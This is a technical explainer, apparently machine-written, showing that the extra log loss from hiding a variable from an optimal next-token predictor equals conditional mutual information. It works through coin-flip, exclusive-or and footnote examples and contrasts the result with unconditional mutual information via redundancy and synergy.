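# The prediction-loss cost of hiding a variable as conditional mutual information

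## Log loss, entropy and the best possible predictor

A language model predicts how a text continues from the part it has received. Withholding a fact from the model, for example because the fact is private or unreliable, can make its predictions worse. For an ideal predictor, the increase in expected log loss is exactly the conditional mutual information between the next piece of text and the hidden fact, given everything else the predictor receives. Most of the definitions needed to state this result go back to Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s.

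Throughout, Y is the next token (a word or piece of a word), X is the inputs that stay visible to the predictor, and Z is the variable someone might hide. All three are random variables whose values occur with definite frequencies across a large population of texts. p stands for those true frequencies, and q for the probabilities a predictor outputs.

### Log loss

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, introduces next-token prediction with the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the ...". A language model does not answer with a single word. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which is why *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) describes the task as classification over the entire vocabulary. The text then goes on in one particular way, and the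 log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that occurred:

log loss = −log q(y)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Suppose the vocabulary holds only three tokens, and the predictor gives "sun" a probability of 1/4, "centre" 1/4 and "star" 1/2. If the next token turns out to be "star", the loss is 1 bit. If it is "sun", the loss is 2 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a token that had a probability of 1/1024 costs 10 bits, a token that had probability 1 costs nothing, and a token that the predictor had ruled out costs infinitely much. (Many machine-learning papers use natural logarithms and count in nats. One nat is about 1.443 bits.)

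Only the probability of the token that occurred enters the score. A predictor gets no credit for having favoured a near-synonym.

Simeone (2018), in *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*, interprets log loss in terms of betting and compression. In the betting interpretation, the predictor spreads a stake over the possible outcomes, and the loss is smaller the more of the stake was on the outcome that occurred. In the compression interpretation, the predictor's probabilities correspond to a code that uses about −log q bits for an outcome of probability q, so a predictor with low log loss is also a good compressor.

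### Entropy and KL divergence

A single loss depends on luck, and the quantity of interest is the average. Suppose the sentence about the Earth in fact goes on with "sun" half the time, "centre" a quarter of the time and "star" a quarter of the time. The predictor above then has an expected loss of ½·2 + ¼·2 + ¼·1 = 1.75 bits (this average is the cross-entropy). A predictor that output the true frequencies would average ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. That second number belongs to the distribution itself and is its entropy:

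H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy measures how uncertain Y is before anyone observes it. Shannon (1948) showed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and that for n possible outcomes it is largest, at log n, when all of them are equally likely.

Conditional entropy is the same measure after one has learned something. For each value of X, take the entropy of Y among the texts with that value, then average over the values of X according to how often they occur:

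H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) log p(y | x)

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Shannon proved that it is never larger than H(Y). This result holds for the average over all values of X, but one particular value can leave Y more uncertain than it was before. For example, an odd turn of phrase may make the rest of a predictable sentence harder to predict.

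The remaining quarter of a bit in the example, the gap between 1.75 and 1.5, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is the expected extra log loss from predicting with q when the truth is p. The order of p and q matters because the divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that happens, whereas giving some probability to things that never happen adds only a finite loss.

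KL divergence is never negative, and much of what follows relies on this fact. The proof uses the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive number t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y)/p(y), multiplying by p(y) and summing over all tokens with p(y) > 0 gives −KL(p ‖ q), in nats, on the left and the sum of q over those tokens minus the sum of p on the right. The sum of p is 1 and the sum of q is at most 1, so the right side is at most zero. Hence KL(p ‖ q) ≥ 0, with equality only if q(y) = p(y) for every token.

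### How the loss splits, and which predictor reaches the floor

Now let the predictor use its inputs, so that it outputs a distribution q(y | x) for each value x. For any one token,

−log q(y | x) = −log p(y | x) + log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

which is true for any q, since the two terms in p(y | x) cancel. Averaging both sides over the true distribution of X and Y gives

expected log loss = H(Y | X) + E[ KL( p(· | X) ‖ q(· | X) ) ]

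Chedid separates the two averages in the second term. The KL divergence averages over next tokens for one fixed input, and E then averages the divergence over inputs.

The first term does not contain q, so changing the predictor cannot change it as long as the inputs stay the same. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) states as a theorem that, for language models, minimising the expected next-token loss is the same problem as minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model, because the two differ only by a constant. The argument is not specific to language. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies the split to models of particle jets and calls the entropy term the irreducible loss.

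The KL term is never negative, so no predictor that receives only X can have an expected log loss below H(Y | X). The term is zero only when the two distributions match, so the only predictor that reaches this minimum is the Bayes-optimal one, which outputs the true conditional distribution p(y | x) for every input that occurs. Its loss is often still large because X leaves Y uncertain.

A trained model's expected loss exceeds the floor by its KL term. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization* divides this gap into the part that even the best model of the given class would have and the part that comes from imperfect optimisation. Chedid gives a numerical example of the floor and the gap. Two contexts are equally likely. After the first, the next token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1; after the second, the probabilities are reversed. If a model's internal summary of the text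 is the same for both contexts, the lowest expected loss its final layer, which turns the summary into a prediction, can achieve is 1 bit, by giving A and B 0.5 each. If the layer has learned to output 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the expected loss is about 1.029 bits, of which 1 bit is entropy and 0.029 bits is KL divergence. More training of the final layer can remove only the 0.029 bits.

### Optimal for which inputs?

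In Chedid's example, a predictor that received the full context could tell the two cases apart and would reach a loss of 0.469 bits. Given only the summary, the Bayes-optimal predictor assigns 50/50 and has a loss of 1 bit. The best possible predictor therefore depends on which inputs it receives, and a model that is near-optimal for one set of inputs may not be near-optimal for a larger set.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies a simple model of documents with hidden topics. Each topic in a fixed list is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. A document is generated by picking a topic at random and drawing every token independently from that topic's distribution. A predictor that has the list but not the document's topic does best by averaging the topics' distributions, weighted by each topic's probability given the tokens so far.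 Cagnetta and Christensen point out that this mixture is the true conditional distribution of the next token given the context, so it minimises the expected loss over all predictors with that input. They also consider an oracle that receives the topic as well. Its minimum loss is lower because it has no uncertainty about the topic.

An example of Chedid's amounts to the smallest such world, with two tokens and two equally likely topics. Under the first topic A has probability 0.8, under the second 0.2. After the tokens AAB the first topic is four times as likely as the second, so its probability is 0.8, and the best prediction for another A is

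0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68

For a predictor that sees only AAB, the correct probability of A is 0.68, because 68% of all documents that begin AAB continue with A. This holds even though neither topic assigns A that probability. The remaining uncertainty is 0.904 bits. An oracle that also received the topic would correctly predict A with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the topic, and face 0.722 bits of uncertainty.

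The best possible predictor depends on the population over which the loss is averaged, as well as on the inputs. Cagnetta and Christensen also derive the optimal predictor for a document whose topic is new, drawn uniformly from all possible distributions over a vocabulary of K tokens. This predictor adds one to the count of each token and divides by the number of tokens seen plus K. With K = 2, it gives A a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6 after AAB, compared with 0.68 in the two-topic world. Both answers are optimal for the same context because the documents come from different sources. Comparing a predictor with and without Z therefore makes sense only if the population is the same in both cases.

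### Mutual information, with and without a condition

Entropies for different sets of inputs can be subtracted from one another, and the differences have names. The mutual information between Y and Z is the fall in uncertainty about Y from learning Z when one knows nothing else:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) = Σ p(y, z) log [p(y | z) / p(y)]

Simeone arrives at mutual information through prediction, as the decrease in average loss from observing a variable rather than having only the prior distribution. The right-hand form expresses it as the average, over all outcomes, of the number of doublings Z adds to the probability of the token that occurs. Mutual information is symmetric, so Z provides as much information about Y as Y does about Z, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

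A predictor of text almost never starts from nothing, however. It has X. The conditional mutual information puts X into every term:

I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)]

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) is the average fall in uncertainty about Y from learning Z when X, the variable after the bar, is already known. It also equals the average KL divergence from the distribution of Y given X and Z to the distribution of Y given X alone, so it is never negative.

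In Chedid's two-context example, X is the model's summary and Z is the full context. The summary leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next token and the full context 0.469 bits, so the conditional mutual information is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, the unit Chedid uses.

### A running example

A small example makes these quantities easier to follow. Z is a fair coin flip, with values 0 and 1. X is a clue that equals Z 90% of the time. Y is the next token, which is also 0 or 1 and equals Z 90% of the time. X and Y are independent given Z, so whether X matches Z has no bearing on whether Y does.

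In a textual version of the example, let Z be whether a writer is British or American, X the spelling of a word early in the document and Y the spelling of a later word. The example assumes that X and Y are independent given Z, although real writers have consistent habits that would keep the two spellings related.

Because the coin is fair and the two error rates are equal, four probabilities describe the whole joint distribution:

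| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| X, Y and Z all agree | 0.81 |
| X and Z agree, Y differs | 0.09 |
| Y and Z agree, X differs | 0.09 |
| X and Y agree, Z differs | 0.01 |

Consider the Bayes-optimal predictor that receives both X and Z. With the coin in hand the clue adds nothing, since X bears on Y only by way of Z, and the predictor gives probability 0.9 to the token that matches the coin. Nine times in ten that token occurs and the loss is −log 0.9 = 0.152 bits. One time in ten the other token occurs and the loss is −log 0.1 = 3.322 bits. The average is the conditional entropy:

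H(Y | X, Z) = 0.9 · 0.152 + 0.1 · 3.322 = 0.469 bits

No predictor, however large or well trained, can have a lower expected log loss on this token from X and Z.

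## Deriving the cost of hiding a variable

Suppose the predictor in the running example loses the coin and has to work from the clue alone. With the coin, its lowest expected log loss was 0.469 bits. Without the coin the minimum is higher, and the cost of hiding Z is the size of that rise. Under three conditions it equals the conditional mutual information between Y and Z given X:

cost of hiding Z = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z) = I(Y; Z | X)

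### The conditions

Both predictors must be Bayes-optimal for their own inputs. A model that always received Z in training but now receives a blank instead will generally not output p(y | x), the best prediction without Z, so its loss can rise by more than I(Y; Z | X).

Both losses must also be averages over the same population of texts. If someone hid the writers' nationality by deleting every American document, the population would change. The difference in loss would then mix the effect of losing Z with the effect of predicting only British texts.

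Finally, the entropies must be finite, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) assumes this to exclude pathological cases. The condition always holds for next-token prediction because the vocabulary is finite. With 100,000 tokens, the entropy of Y is at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, whatever it is conditioned on.

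The equality between the improvement in loss and the mutual information is also specific to log loss. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a mathematical review of how systems learn from people's corrections, points out that under other loss functions, extra information still cannot raise the lowest expected loss, because an optimal predictor can ignore it.

### From the chain rule

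The chain rule for mutual information splits what X and Z together reveal about Y into the part that X provides and the part that Z adds. For a single outcome,

log [p(y | x, z) / p(y)] = log [p(y | x) / p(y)] + log [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)]

because the two terms in p(y | x) cancel. Averaging each term over the true distribution of X, Y and Z gives

I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X)

Without any inputs the lowest expected loss is H(Y), and mutual information is the largest reduction below that baseline. Hence

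lowest expected loss from X = H(Y) − I(Y; X)

lowest expected loss from X and Z = H(Y) − I(Y; X, Z)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels H(Y) and leaves I(Y; X, Z) − I(Y; X), which equals I(Y; Z | X) by the chain rule.

Catt uses the chain rule in this way to calculate the effect of a short memory. A forecaster who keeps only the most recent observations of a series incurs extra prediction loss equal to the conditional mutual information between the future value and the discarded observations, given the ones that remain. The same applies to a language model with a limited context window, where X is the tokens in the window and Z is everything before them. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, study predictors that must learn an unknown source from a single sequence. Their upper bound on the predictor's excess loss has one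 term for the difficulty of learning the source and another for memory. The memory term is the extra loss from hiding the observations before the window, averaged over windows of every length up to the whole sequence.

### As a difference between two minimum losses

A shorter derivation skips the baseline. The lowest expected loss of any predictor that receives only X is H(Y | X), and the lowest for one that receives both X and Z is H(Y | X, Z). The cost of hiding Z is the difference, H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z), which is I(Y; Z | X) by definition.

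Most papers take this route, though they usually present the result as the benefit of adding an input. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines the benefit of side information, for any loss function, as the lowest expected loss without it minus the lowest expected loss with it, and traces the idea to the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1962. It also proves that, when the outcome has at least three possible values, log loss is essentially the only loss for which this benefit meets a natural consistency requirement. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), on early warnings that a dialogue is about to fail, calls the identity a standard result. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) applies it to a model's internal attention patterns, as extra evidence about the quality of the model's reasoning.

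The closest match to the setting here is *Steerable by Design* (2026), where a language model predicts a segment of text Y from its context X and a control signal Z. The difference between the minimum losses with and without Z is again I(Y; Z | X). The paper uses this to show that a model's expected loss can fall below H(Y | X), the minimum without Z, only if its predictions depend on Z.

### As an expected KL divergence

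Both derivations so far give the total cost without showing which texts it comes from. For that it helps to start from the two expected losses and keep Z in view:

cost = E[−log p(Y | X)] − E[−log p(Y | X, Z)]

The first expectation does not involve Z. Averaging it over Z as well changes nothing, provided that X and Y have the same joint distribution in both terms, and this is the step that needs a single population. The two logarithms then combine:

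cost = E[ log ( p(Y | X, Z) / p(Y | X) ) ]

Next, take the average in two stages, first over next tokens for a fixed pair of values x and z, and then over the pairs:

cost = Σ p(x, z) Σ p(y | x, z) log [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)]

The inner sum is a KL divergence, so

cost = E[ KL( p(· | X, Z) ‖ p(· | X) ) ]

Hiding Z increases the prediction loss by how far, on average, the prediction without Z is from the prediction with Z. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) uses the same derivation for a predictor that receives a summary of its input instead of the input itself. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) measures the error of the best short-window predictor by its KL divergence from the predictor that uses the entire history. It finds that the error at each step equals the conditional mutual information between the next observation and the part of the past outside the window.

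This result also follows directly from splitting expected loss into entropy and KL divergence. A predictor without Z is equivalent to one that receives both X and Z but ignores Z. The lowest expected loss achievable with X and Z is H(Y | X, Z), and any loss above that is expected KL divergence. For the best predictor that ignores Z, this excess is I(Y; Z | X). It is irreducible if the predictor has only X, but a predictor that also has Z could avoid it by using Z.

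### What the predictor without Z does instead

The distribution p(y | x) is related to the predictions the predictor would have made with Z:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

The topic mixtures in the previous section were weighted averages of this kind, with the topic as Z. *Prediction with a Short Memory* uses the same fact for a source whose starting state is hidden. The best prediction without the state is a weighted average of the prediction given the true state and the prediction given that the source began in some other state.

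In the running example, the clue is right 90% of the time. If it is right, the next token matches it with probability 0.9, and if it is wrong, with probability 0.1. The predictor without the coin therefore gives the token that matches the clue a probability of

0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82

Predicting as if the most probable value of Z were certain gives a higher expected loss than averaging over the values of Z. The token that matches the clue would get a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.82. Because the token matches the clue only 82% of the time, the expected loss would be 0.82 · 0.152 + 0.18 · 3.322 = 0.723 bits, compared with 0.680 bits for the average. The extra 0.043 bits come from overconfidence and are not part of the cost of hiding Z, because a better predictor with the same inputs would avoid them.

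### The cost in the running example

With a probability of 0.82 on the token that matches the clue, the loss is 0.286 bits when that token occurs and 2.474 bits when the other one does. The average is

H(Y | X) = 0.82 · 0.286 + 0.18 · 2.474 = 0.680 bits

and the cost of hiding the coin follows by subtraction:

I(Y; Z | X) = 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits

The chain rule gives the same number. Without any inputs, the next token is equally likely to be either of two values, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the clue reduces this entropy by 0.320 bits, and knowing both the clue and the coin reduces it by 0.531 bits. The difference is again 0.211 bits.

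The KL route needs the loss in each of the four cases:

| What happens | Probability | Loss without Z (bits) | Loss with Z (bits) | Rise in loss from hiding Z (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z all agree | 0.81 | 0.286 | 0.152 | 0.134 |
| X and Z agree, Y differs | 0.09 | 2.474 | 3.322 | −0.848 |
| Y and Z agree, X differs | 0.09 | 2.474 | 0.152 | 2.322 |
| X and Y agree, Z differs | 0.01 | 0.286 | 3.322 | −3.036 |

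When the clue is right, the next token matches the coin nine times in ten, so the expected rise is 0.9 · 0.134 − 0.1 · 0.848 = 0.036 bits. When the clue is wrong, it is 0.9 · 2.322 − 0.1 · 3.036 = 1.786 bits. These are the two KL divergences, and weighting them by how often each situation occurs gives

0.9 · 0.036 + 0.1 · 1.786 = 0.211 bits

The misleading clues account for 0.179 of the 0.211 bits of added loss, or about 85%, although they make up only 10% of the cases. In the spelling version, hiding the writer's nationality barely worsens predictions for a British writer whose first telling word had a British spelling, but worsens them a lot for one who happened to begin with an American spelling. The entropies do not show this difference, because learning the coin reduces the uncertainty about the next token from 0.680 to 0.469 bits whether the clue was right or wrong.

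Two rows of the table are negative. In one text out of ten, the next token does not match the coin, and the predictor without the coin has the lower loss because it put less probability on the matching token. The cost is an average, and *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* notes that, in its own version of the result, improvement is not guaranteed in every case.

The last column also suggests a way to measure the cost without knowing any of the true probabilities: run both predictors on many texts and average the difference in loss. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, build a method on this idea. Their system decides which piece of information to acquire next, for example which test to order for a patient. They prove that if the classifier is Bayes-optimal, the expected fall in loss from one more feature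 equals its conditional mutual information with the answer, for the particular values already observed. They then train a second network to predict that fall and acquire the feature with the largest predicted value. (With an imperfect classifier the estimates can err in either direction.)

### Why the cost is never negative, and how large it can be

The cost is never negative, because a KL divergence is never negative. This holds even for a fixed clue and a fixed coin, as long as we average over the tokens that might follow. The cost is zero only if the predictions with and without Z are the same for every pair of clue and coin values that occurs.

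The increase in loss from hiding Z has two upper limits. One is H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the next token that remains once X is known, because the loss without Z is H(Y | X) and the loss with Z cannot be negative.

The other limit comes from the symmetry of conditional mutual information in Y and Z. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) = p(z | x, y) / p(z | x)

and taking logarithms and averaging gives a second formula for the same cost, which *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) sets beside the first:

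I(Y; Z | X) = H(Z | X) − H(Z | X, Y)

For discrete Z, the last term is never negative, so the cost is at most H(Z | X), the uncertainty that X leaves about the hidden variable. The cost is also how much a reader who already had X would learn about Z from the next token. In the running example, the clue leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the coin, and 0.258 bits remain after the next token, so the cost is again 0.211 bits.

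The limit H(Z | X) is often the more useful of the two because it requires no knowledge of Y. Hiding a yes-or-no fact can raise the expected loss on a token by at most 1 bit. If the remaining inputs let a reader guess the fact correctly 90% of the time, the limit falls to 0.469 bits. Both limits apply to the average over texts, so the increase on a particular text can exceed them, as with the 1.786 bits for a misleading clue.

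### An application to robot data

Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique (2026), in *From Association to Decision Value*, provide a case in which the cost reaches both limits. They asked whether one can predict which collections of demonstrations will train a good robot. The demonstrations came from simulated four-legged robots walking to an object. For each of 136 collections, they put the demonstrator (the program that produced the demonstrations) in 24 situations, each with two goals that required opposite turns, and recorded how often its first action changed with the goal.

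Here Y is the action, X the situation and Z the goal. The two goals are equally likely, and the situation and goal together determine the demonstrator's action. In a situation where the action changes with the goal, someone who knows only the situation faces two equally likely actions and a loss of 1 bit. Knowing the goal reduces the loss to zero, so the cost of hiding it is 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty about the action and all the uncertainty about the goal. If the action stays the same, the cost is zero. The average cost in bits is therefore the fraction of situations in which the action changes. A demonstrator whose action changed in 12 of the 24 situations would have an average cost of 0.5 bits.

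Serikbayev and colleagues derive the identity in an appendix as the difference between two lowest log losses, and call this difference the "ideal log-loss value" of the goal for predicting the demonstrator's actions. They add that the identity is not a theorem about optimisation, what finite models learn, or whether the actions are correct. For example, hiding the goal raises the lowest log loss by 1 bit whether the demonstrator turns the right way for both goals or the wrong way for both.

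Their experiment is a reason to take the warning seriously. On 80 held-out collections, they compared two forecasts of how well a model trained on each collection would choose its first turn. Both forecasts used how often the demonstrator had been correct, among other things, and one also used the switch rate. Adding the switch rate improved the log score by 0.059 nats on average, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.133, so the true gain may be zero. The researchers then used each forecast to pick the best 16 collections. Models trained on the collections picked without the switch rate were right in 83.8% of test situations, compared with 81.1% for those picked with it.

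## Why unconditional mutual information gives the wrong cost

Hiding Z raises the prediction loss by the conditional mutual information between Z and the next token Y, given the context that stays visible. The unconditional I(Y; Z) instead measures how much Z reveals about Y on its own. In the running example, hiding the coin raises the loss by 0.211 bits, while I(Y; Z) is 0.531 bits, about two and a half times as much.

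The figure of 0.531 bits is correct for a predictor with no other inputs. But the predictor in the example also has the clue, which supplies 0.320 of those bits on its own, so hiding the coin removes only the other 0.211.

### The gap between the two figures

The chain rule gives the exact size of the error. The information that X and Y together provide about Z is the same whichever of them comes first:

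I(Z; X, Y) = I(X; Z) + I(Y; Z | X)

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Y; Z) + I(X; Z | Y)

Equating the right-hand sides and rearranging gives

I(Y; Z) − I(Y; Z | X) = I(X; Z) − I(X; Z | Y)

The left side is the unconditional figure minus the cost, so it is negative if the unconditional figure is too low. In the running example, X and Y each match the coin 90% of the time and are interchangeable, so both sides are 0.531 − 0.211 = 0.320 bits.

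Applying the chain rule to I(X; Y, Z) gives a third expression for the same gap, I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | Z). Since conditional mutual information is never negative, I(Y; Z) can exceed the cost by at most the smaller of I(X; Z) and I(X; Y). If the visible inputs share little information with the hidden variable, I(Y; Z) cannot overestimate the cost by much, though it can still greatly underestimate it.

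The gap can have either sign because X and Z can be related to Y in two different ways. Redundancy is information about Y that X and Z both carry. Synergy is information about Y that appears only when X and Z are seen together. Z may also carry unique information, which X lacks and which does not depend on X. When Z disappears, the predictor keeps the redundant information, because X still carries it, but loses the synergy, because X alone cannot supply it. Hence

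I(Y; Z) = unique information in Z + redundancy

cost of hiding Z = unique information in Z + synergy

and the gap between them is redundancy minus synergy. This reading comes from Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, who also point out its main weakness. In one of their examples, half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy cancel. The gap is then zero, and I(Y; Z) equals the cost by coincidence.

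The gap is usually called interaction information, which goes back to a 1954 paper by William McGill. Authors disagree about its sign, so interpreting a value requires checking the definition used. Williams and Beer subtract the unconditional mutual information from the conditional, as do Jakulin and Bratko in *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, so a positive value means that synergy predominates. Hernández, Zanette and Samengo (2015), in *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables*, subtract in the opposite order and call the result co-information, so a positive value indicates redundancy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) also uses the opposite order but keeps the name interaction information.

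### When the unconditional figure is too high

Jakulin and Bratko give an everyday example of redundancy. Rain and lightning tend to occur together, so rain is evidence of lightning. But rain adds nothing for someone who already knows there is a storm. Hiding the rain from a predictor that already has the storm as an input would therefore not increase its loss, even though rain on its own predicts lightning well.

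I(Y; Z) is also never too low under two other conditions. One is that X and Y are independent given Z. Then I(X; Y | Z) is zero and the excess is I(X; Y), the information that the visible inputs provide about the next token. The running example satisfies this condition, since the clue gives information about the next token only through the coin.

The other is that X and Z are independent given Y, in which case the excess is I(X; Z). Suppose the next token is the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely, and two students have each written down an answer. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first student's answer, X, is visible, and the second's, Z, is hidden. Hiding Z would raise the prediction loss by 0.531 bits if X were unavailable, but raises it by only 0.211 bits when X is visible. These numbers match the running example because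 the two situations differ only in that Y and Z are swapped, and conditional mutual information is symmetric in Y and Z.

How far I(Y; Z) overstates the cost depends on how good the visible inputs are. Changing the reliability of the clue in the running example, and nothing else, gives the following figures:

| How often the clue matches the coin | I(Y; Z) (bits) | Cost of hiding Z (bits) | Excess, I(X; Y) (bits) |
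|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.531 | 0.412 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.320 |
| 99% | 0.531 | 0.025 | 0.506 |
| 100% | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

The second column never changes because I(Y; Z) does not involve the clue. Its value is right only when the clue matches the coin half the time and so carries no information about it. When the clue matches 99% of the time, the value is more than twenty times too high. At 100%, the clue is a copy of the coin, so hiding the coin does not increase the prediction loss.

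Several mediocre clues can together be as informative as one good one. Suppose the predictor sees two clues, each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree in 82% of cases, and the coin then almost always matches them. In the other 18% they cancel out, leaving the predictor as if it had no clue. The average cost of hiding the coin is 0.120 bits. With three such clues it is 0.060 bits, about a ninth of I(Y; Z).

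### When the unconditional figure is too low

I(Y; Z) does not always overstate the cost. Let X and Z be two independent fair coin flips, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 0 if the flips match and 1 if they differ. In a text version, a sentence compares the two flips and the next token is "same" or "different".

Someone who knows only Z still considers the two tokens equally likely, so I(Y; Z) = 0. The token can be predicted with certainty from both flips together. If X is visible, hiding Z therefore raises the minimum loss from 0 to 1 bit and leaves the predictor with no information about the token. Measuring this increase by I(Y; Z) would incorrectly give 0 bits.

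*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls the exclusive-or the canonical example of synergy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, describe a similar case in which one letter contains an encrypted message and another explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter on its own reveals anything about the message. If both letters contained the same unencrypted message, they would be redundant, and losing one would not matter.

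The exclusive-or is an extreme case of a general rule. Whenever X and Z are independent, I(X; Z) is zero and the identity for the gap becomes

cost of hiding Z = I(Y; Z) + I(X; Z | Y)

The last term cannot be negative, so for independent X and Z the unconditional figure is either exactly right or too low. In the coin-flip sentence, the last term is a full bit. The two flips have nothing to do with each other, but to a reader who knows that the sentence ends with "same", either flip reveals the other. (By the third expression for the gap, the same rule holds whenever X and Y are independent.)

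Hiding a variable Z from a predictor of Y can raise its expected loss by more or less than I(Y; Z), depending on the predictor's other inputs. *Synergy and Redundancy Dominated Effects in Time Series via Transfer Entropy* (2022) proves this for variables combined by a logical "and". As a textual example of its theorem, suppose that half of all documents use footnotes, and that half of the sentences in each kind of document make a claim that needs a source. A sentence ends with a footnote mark exactly when it makes such a claim and the document uses footnotes. Let Z be whether the document uses footnotes, and Y whether a mark comes next. If the predictor has no other inputs, hiding Z raises its expected loss by 0.311 bits.

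If the predictor can see whether the current sentence makes a claim that needs a source, hiding Z raises the expected prediction loss by 0.5 bits. Half of the sentences make no such claim, so no mark follows and Z is irrelevant. In the other half, Z determines whether a mark follows, so hiding it raises the loss by 1 bit. If the predictor instead sees only whether an earlier sentence ended with a footnote mark, hiding Z raises the expected loss by 0.238 bits, because a mark there proves that the document uses footnotes and the absence of one is some evidence that it does not. So I(Y; Z) is too low by 0.189 bits in the first case and too high by 0.074 bits in the second, although the joint distribution of Y and Z is the same in both.

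### Separating redundancy from synergy

Interaction information gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, so *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* rejects it as a measure of redundancy. Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition to measure the two separately. For two sources, it splits what X and Z together reveal about Y into four parts: redundancy, information unique to X, information unique to Z, and synergy. Shannon's quantities give only three equations for these four unknowns, so one part needs a new definition.

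Williams and Beer define redundancy as an average over the values of Y. For each value, they take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it. Critics soon found a case where this seems wrong. If X and Z are independent fair bits and Y is the pair (X, Z), the definition gives one bit of redundancy, although X and Z share no information.

Many replacements followed. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Part of the difficulty is that several properties researchers wanted from a measure of redundancy are provably incompatible. The choice of measure can make a large difference. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) applies a range of measures to one small distribution. Under several measures, everything that each source reveals on its own is redundant. Others give zero redundancy, and one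 gives a negative amount.

This dispute does not affect the cost of hiding Z, which is the sum of synergy and the information unique to Z. In the footnote example with the current sentence's claim visible, the cost is 0.5 bits under either of two measures. Setting redundancy equal to the smaller of I(Y; X) and I(Y; Z), a popular choice, gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. A measure that found no redundancy because X and Z are independent would give 0.311 bits of information unique to Z and 0.189 bits of synergy.

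In the running example, every decomposition with no negative parts gives the same values. The clue adds nothing once the predictor has the coin, so the information unique to the clue and the synergy must both be zero. That leaves 0.320 bits of redundancy and 0.211 bits unique to the coin.

### Which error is likelier in text

When the hidden variable is a fact that shapes a whole passage, such as its topic or the writer's nationality, unconditional mutual information seems more likely to overstate the increase in prediction loss than to understate it. Such a fact usually leaves several signs in the text, and once a few of them are visible, the fact itself improves prediction much less. Understatement seems more likely when the hidden item is useful only in combination with the visible text, as with the key to a code or a yes-or-no question that the next token answers. These are judgements,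 and the available measurements cover only a few kinds of text.

Hernández and colleagues begin with an example that looks like synergy, but their figures show that its three words are redundant in the book they analyzed. "Cell" may suggest a phone or a prisoner, and "wax" a candle or an ear, but together they point to "bee" or "honey". The figures come from dividing Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* into 512 parts of 295 words and recording which words appeared in each part.

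Let Y be whether "bee" appears in a part, X whether "cell" does, and Z whether "wax" does. The entropy of Z is 0.150 bits, and X provides 0.122 bits of information about it, which leaves 0.028 bits. The cost of hiding Z can be no larger than the uncertainty that X leaves about Z, so it is at most 0.028 bits. Hernández and colleagues also prove an inequality that sets a minimum for I(Y; Z):

I(Y; Z) ≥ I(X; Y) + I(X; Z) − H(X) = 0.120 + 0.122 − 0.201 = 0.041 bits

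The unconditional figure is therefore too high by at least 0.013 bits. In a collection that also included texts about phones and prisons, "cell" would be a weaker sign of bees and the result might be different.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, measured the gap more directly. They selected the 325 claims with exactly two premises from student essays in which annotators had marked each claim and its supporting premises. They used a language model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, to compute the probability of each claim's text given both premises, only one of them, and neither. From these probabilities, they calculated the information that the two premises provide together about the claim, minus the sum of what each provides alone. If Y is the claim and X and Z are the premises, this difference equals I(Y; Z | X) − I(Y; Z) by the chain rule.

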